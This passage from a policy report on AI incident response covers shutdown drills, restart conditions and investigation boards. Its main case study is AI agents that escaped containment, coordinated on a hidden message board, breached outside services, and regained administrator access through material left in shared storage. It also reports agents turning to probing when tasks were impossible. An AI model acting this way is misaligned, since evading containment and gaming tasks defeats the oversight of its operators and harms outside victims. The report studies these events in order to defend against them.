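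Speeding up these calls without any other change could endanger patients. A second person at the contact point had warned centre C six minutes after the trigger, but C needed another 32 minutes to get ready because its paper maps were locked in a manager's office. The delay did no harm in the drill because the developer didn't restore the earlier version until 42 minutes after the trigger. With faster calls, the developer would be ready at minute 24 and, under the plan, would go ahead at minute 30 even if some centres hadn't confirmed. Centre C wouldn't be ready until minute 35, so it could lose its agent five minutes too early.

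The planners should therefore move the maps that day and raise the time limit for restoring the model from 30 to 40 minutes. The longer limit would leave the hospital and other users on the faulty version for up to ten extra minutes, so the planners should lower it again once a repeat drill shows that C can switch in 20 minutes.

Exercises should also measure errors, not just speed. Suppose staff working on paper send a suitable ambulance to the right place for 54 of the 60 invented calls, and observers then run the same calls through the faulty update. If the agent gets only four wrong, switching to paper caused more errors than the fault would have, and the trigger may be too sensitive. But with so few calls the difference could be chance, and the agent's four errors might be more dangerous than the dispatchers' six, so planners should look at each error before changing the trigger.

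### How exercises mislead

Organisers who need a favourable report tend to write a scenario that the participants can handle. The most common shortcut is to assume that a step works, for example by giving participants a complete list of affected customers, which nobody has in reality. An outsider who will not be judged on the result should write the scenario and include at least one failure that the plan doesn't mention.

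Announcing the exact date also makes the service look better prepared than it is, because managers put their best people on the shift and somebody checks the phone numbers the day before. Complete surprise is risky for an ambulance service, but the organisers can announce a four-week window and tell only the emergency manager and the extra staff which night they have chosen.

Senior decision-makers often send someone else to exercises, and that person may assume that the boss would approve a shutdown. The RAND games had a similar problem because the European players, though senior officials, were playing cabinet members and had to guess what a minister would do about a company the government had funded. The person with the authority to approve a complete shutdown should take part at least once a year. In another exercise, the observers can declare that person unreachable and see whether the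 deputy acts.

Improvement from one exercise to the next can be misleading too. West and Gologorsky give the example of an analyst who completes a technical task with 50% accuracy in four hours and, 24 days later, completes a comparable one with 75% accuracy in three hours. This comparison is a good way to track progress if the second task is as hard and as unfamiliar as the first. If the ambulance drill reused the same errors, staff at centre B would report them at once because they remembered them. The organisers should change the errors and the missing contact, but start and finish each measurement at the same points as before.

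An exercise is wasted if nobody acts on its report. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) notes that closing a repair ticket shows only that somebody completed an action, and recommends repeating the relevant test. For centre C, this could mean a 20-minute drill with one shift and the newly moved maps. Only changes that affect how the organisations work together, such as the new order of calls, would need a full exercise with every player.

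### Who sees the results and what counts as a pass

An honest report of an exercise lists weaknesses that an attacker could use, and a victim's lawyer might later quote it. But if only the participants see it, other organisations may rely on a fallback that failed in the exercise. The neighbouring regions that would lend ambulances need to know that centre C takes 38 minutes to switch, but not how the developer's access controls work. The regulator should receive the times, the failures and the date of the next test. The public could receive a short summary of what the exercise covered and whether the participants fixed the problems.

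DORA uses a similar division for threat-led tests. The firm sends its authority a summary of the findings and its plans to fix them, and the authority confirms that the test met the requirements. The firm can show that confirmation to authorities in other EU countries without sharing the testers' full report.

If a regulator could fine a company for every failure in an exercise, the company would have a strong reason to choose an easy scenario. Planners can avoid this by holding two kinds of exercise. Participants could run most of them to learn, with no penalty for a poor result, but the regulator could still penalise a company that failed to correct a serious weakness. An outside examiner would run the others, such as the surprise shutdown drill proposed above, which would have a pass mark.

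Teams need to agree on what counts as success before a joint exercise can be graded pass or fail. FedScoop notes that one team may count an alert as a success while another also expects investigation and containment. In its example, a security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the notice to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs. That team would pass if success required only an alert, so a better definition for a joint exercise is that the intruder has been stopped, the essential service is still running and the partner can use the evidence.

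Shared criteria would also show whether the authorities had done their part. The FBI's new cyber strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. An exercise should time both the warning and the operator's response, because speed in one achieves little if the other is slow. For example, a warning that arrives in ten minutes is of little use if the operator needs three hours to find somebody who can act on it.

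The strongest objection is that one pass mark can't suit every service. A fifteen-minute limit may be too long for a service that ranks possible strokes and needlessly strict for one that writes discharge letters. Companies could also train for the published test and neglect everything else. Regulators can reduce the first problem by standardizing how times are measured but basing each operator's limit on the longest interruption its service can tolerate. They can reduce the second by having the examiner choose the scenario and keep it secret until the day of the exercise.

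Many organisations would first have to find out how quickly they can stop an AI system. In ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll, a separate survey from the one on exercises, 56% of more than 3,400 respondents worldwide did not know how quickly they could shut down AI after a security incident. Among European respondents, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system, and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour.

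## Restarting the system and investigating the failure

Unlike a drill, which ends at a set time, a real shutdown requires somebody to decide when to switch the system back on, often before anyone fully understands what went wrong. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, two days after learning that something had taken over one of its internal services. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

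### Five conditions for restarting

The table lists what a decision-maker should ask for, and how far OpenAI had got when it restarted.

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | OpenAI on 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the cause | An explanation that accounts for every alert | Not met: the leaders of incident response didn't know about the agents' message board |
| The system has lost the access it gained | A list of every account, password and file it created or took | Met for the access staff knew about: they had revoked credentials and rebuilt the service |
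| Containment is stronger and has survived an attack | Results of a serious attempt to break out | Stronger, but agents soon found another way out |
| Dependent services are ready | A reply from each one, agreeing a time | OpenAI had told the software's maker about the flaw |
| A named executive accepts the remaining risk | A signed note of what is still unknown | Unclear: OpenAI has since promised to settle who approves a restart |

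The October guidance from US agencies supports most of this list. Johnson reports that the agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before a company relies on them. They also want staff to search for hidden footholds and secret channels between agents. Executives should decide whether to restart only after hearing about the relevant risks.

Making an executive responsible has a drawback, because the same person may also be responsible for the release date. The head of security should therefore have to agree, and the company should record any disagreement.

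Services that depend on the system need notice before it restarts, because a restart can cause new accidents. If a hospital's prescribing agent comes back online while nurses are still entering orders from paper, some patients could get the same drug twice.

### Why lifting containment early brings the danger back

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A contained system may be intact but unable to act. If responders restore its network access and computing power before neutralising it, the threat returns.

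OpenAI had this problem twice in July. The first time, staff had rebuilt the compromised service but kept using a model that had trained while the message board existed, and on 8 July agents running on that model built a new board in the clean service. The second time, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

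Responders therefore have to investigate what the model has learned and what it has left for other models to find, as well as check the servers. After an accidental failure, neutralising the system may be as simple as switching off the mechanism through which the agents interact. If the system is adversarial and may have hidden copies of itself, replacing the affected hardware would give almost complete confidence that it had been neutralised, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this except after an extreme disaster.

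### A staged return

Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders have verified that the threat is gone. For the faulty ambulance agent in the sample plan, a staged return could look like this:

1. The repaired agent handles recorded calls on a machine with no outside connection.
2. It receives live calls, but only observers see its answers.
3. One dispatch centre uses it, and a dispatcher approves every decision.
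4. A third of the centres use it, with paper and radio ready.
5. All centres use it.

The restart pauses after each stage so that the named executive and the emergency manager can review the results. If the original error reappears, the agent should go back to stage 1, because nobody has understood the cause yet.

Stages should be longer for rarer faults. If the agent still got 1% of calls wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly, so 300 clean calls are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. For a fault that affects one call in 1,000, the centre would need about 3,000 clean calls for equally good evidence. This reasoning works for accidents, but a system that was working against its operators could behave well until the last stage. A clean record would then be weak evidence that it was safe, and responders would have to rely on the checks of access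 and containment.

After July, OpenAI became more cautious, approving restarts one workload at a time and not automatically clearing even its lower-risk hacking tests. In August it announced that it had paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller runs were continuing while the largest planned one stayed on hold. In September the company stopped training its latest models again after finding that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reported that the company expects to need more pauses. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its new containment, and discussed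 resuming frontier training.

#### Pressure to restart early

A pause costs money and takes time. In the three months to June, OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, and investors were comparing its growth unfavourably with Anthropic's. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Political pressure can also discourage a pause. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

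Some of the pressure to restart is legitimate. After three days of working on paper, a dispatch centre's staff are tired, and its patients may be safer with an imperfect agent. The emergency manager should be able to record the harm the outage is causing and ask for a limited restart, such as using an earlier version of the agent for ambulances only. But they can't judge whether containment works, and shouldn't certify it.

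The best protection is to write the restart conditions before an incident, when nobody has a deadline to meet. For failures graded Level 3 or higher on the scale above, a joint plan could also require an outside examiner to confirm that the system has lost its access and that the new containment has withstood an attack. Customers would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own account of both.

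### Who should investigate

Operators need to decide within days whether to restart a system, but a full investigation may take months. The two can also conflict, because rebuilding a server can destroy evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding the service, and any plan should require this step.

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
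| The company | Has the logs and the staff, and can start within the hour | Judges its own conduct |
| A firm the company hires | Brings experience from other break-ins | The client sets its terms and pays it |
| A regulator | Can compel answers, within its statute | May look mainly for broken rules, and may have missed the problem itself |
| An independent board | Can examine companies and regulators alike | Slow to start, and depends on politicians for members and money |

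The July investigation used the first two. OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The three outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the poor conditions they worked under. They had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's Sol model to read them, although Sol had been involved in the attack. They could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They received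 a much fuller set of data only near the end, and it changed their view of what the agents had been trying to do. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the warning signs and the second takeover on 19 July.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers, since no law required it to. They stated, in text reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Their report was in some ways more informative than the company's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June would be more useful to other companies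 in joint planning than another list of technical flaws.

The main objection is that the company under investigation chose the investigators, the dates and the data. A better contract would let the outside investigators set the period, question staff in private and publish without the company's approval, except for security details. A joint plan could have developers sign such a contract in advance with two or three qualified teams.

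#### What the Cyber Safety Review Board achieved

Aviation solved a similar problem with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone. It lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical experts, but keeps their lawyers and insurers out.

The United States has already tried to apply this approach to computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes a 2021 order by President Biden that called for a review board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The part-time members of the resulting Cyber Safety Review Board were government officials and security experts from private companies. Its best-known report, in 2024, covered a Chinese group's theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that Microsoft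 could have prevented the break-in, and its repeated questions led the company to correct a public explanation of how the hackers had got in.

That was a success for a board that couldn't demand evidence, but it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, although Biden's order had asked for that review first. Its members' jobs also created conflicts of interest. The Washington Times (2024) reported from a Senate hearing that these would be hard to eliminate, because security experts move between government and industry. At the same hearing, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council argued that the board needed subpoena power for cases in which a company had profits to protect. Because the board existed only by presidential order, the Trump administration was able to dismiss all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into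 US phone companies.

#### The two review-board bills

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would establish by law a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks. The president would nominate its five members and the Senate would confirm them. Members would serve five-year terms, and no party could hold more than three seats. The NTSB has the same structure. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would coordinate with the commerce secretary but work separately from enforcement, and it would not assign fault or liability. It could also review near-misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

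The bill covers attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure is debatable. In June, OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal of Australia's social services agency. A US board might have no mandate to examine that breach. A faulty update that sent ambulances to the wrong addresses would not be an attack. A board for systemic failures should also be able to investigate outages and malfunctions.

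A bipartisan bill followed in November, amid a series of technology outages. According to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the bill would create a review board, add safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents, and bring closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

Under either bill, access to evidence is the most important detail. A witness can describe what an agent did, but the July researchers' experience suggests investigators also need complete logs and supervised use of the model. The law should require developers to keep an unaltered copy of any model involved in a serious incident until the board releases it.

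Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then take the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). That may help Markey if he reintroduces his bill, but the president would still have to sign it and nominate the members.

### Candour and liability

Candid answers to an investigator carry the same legal risk as the candid incident reports discussed above, so companies usually conduct the inquiry through lawyers. OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside counsel. In the United States, this arrangement can keep an expert's work confidential in a lawsuit, though not always. In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach even though lawyers had commissioned it.

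This helps staff speak candidly inside the company but does little for other developers, who see only what the lawyers agree to release. Staff could also speak freely to a no-fault board, which would publish the lessons. For this to work, courts would have to exclude the interviews and the board's analysis from evidence, under a rule like the one for air accidents described above.

Victims could still use the logs, the times of alerts and the company's earlier warnings in court. Anyone who lies to the board or destroys evidence should lose the protection. Regulators should remain free to run their own case, as long as they gather their own evidence.

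Investigations on the aviation model are slow, and legal changes can't fix that. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about eight months to review the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion, and an AI developer may replace its model twice in that time. An AI board should publish the basic facts within about 30 days and issue urgent recommendations whenever it has enough evidence.

### From a finding to a standard

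Recommendations have an effect only when someone turns them into requirements that others can check. One of OpenAI's own findings shows how this could work. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, apparently because agents that could not succeed honestly looked for another way.

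Developers need hard tasks to measure what a model can do, so standards should still allow them. They should also require that agents have an approved way to report that a task looks impossible, and that monitoring tighten when an agent works on one for unusually long. NIST could publish this requirement as draft guidance while two developers try it. An examiner could then hide ten impossible tasks in a test and count how many agents stop and how many start probing the network. If most still probe, NIST should change the requirement.

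Someone also has to be accountable when recommendations are not carried out. The US transportation secretary must formally tell the NTSB within 90 days whether the department will adopt each of its recommendations. NIST, CISA and the developers could agree to respond to an AI investigation board by the same deadline.

#### What near-misses add

Serious incidents are too rare to reveal most patterns, but near-misses can reveal some of them. Two escapes in a year that both involved leftover passwords could be a coincidence, but the same problem in 20 of 50 near-misses would be hard to dismiss.

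Near-misses also come earlier than serious failures. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and the break-in at Hugging Face came in July. A report on the failed attempt would have given OpenAI 18 days to close that route and let other developers check whether their own agents were trying the same thing.

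People have to be willing to send such reports. In US aviation, pilots send theirs to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports and has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI scheme could copy both the confidentiality and the protection from penalties, with a research body rather than an enforcement agency receiving the reports.

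The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a developer that reports 30 near-misses a month may have better monitors than one that reports three. If regulators ranked companies by their totals, careful developers would learn to report fewer near-misses.
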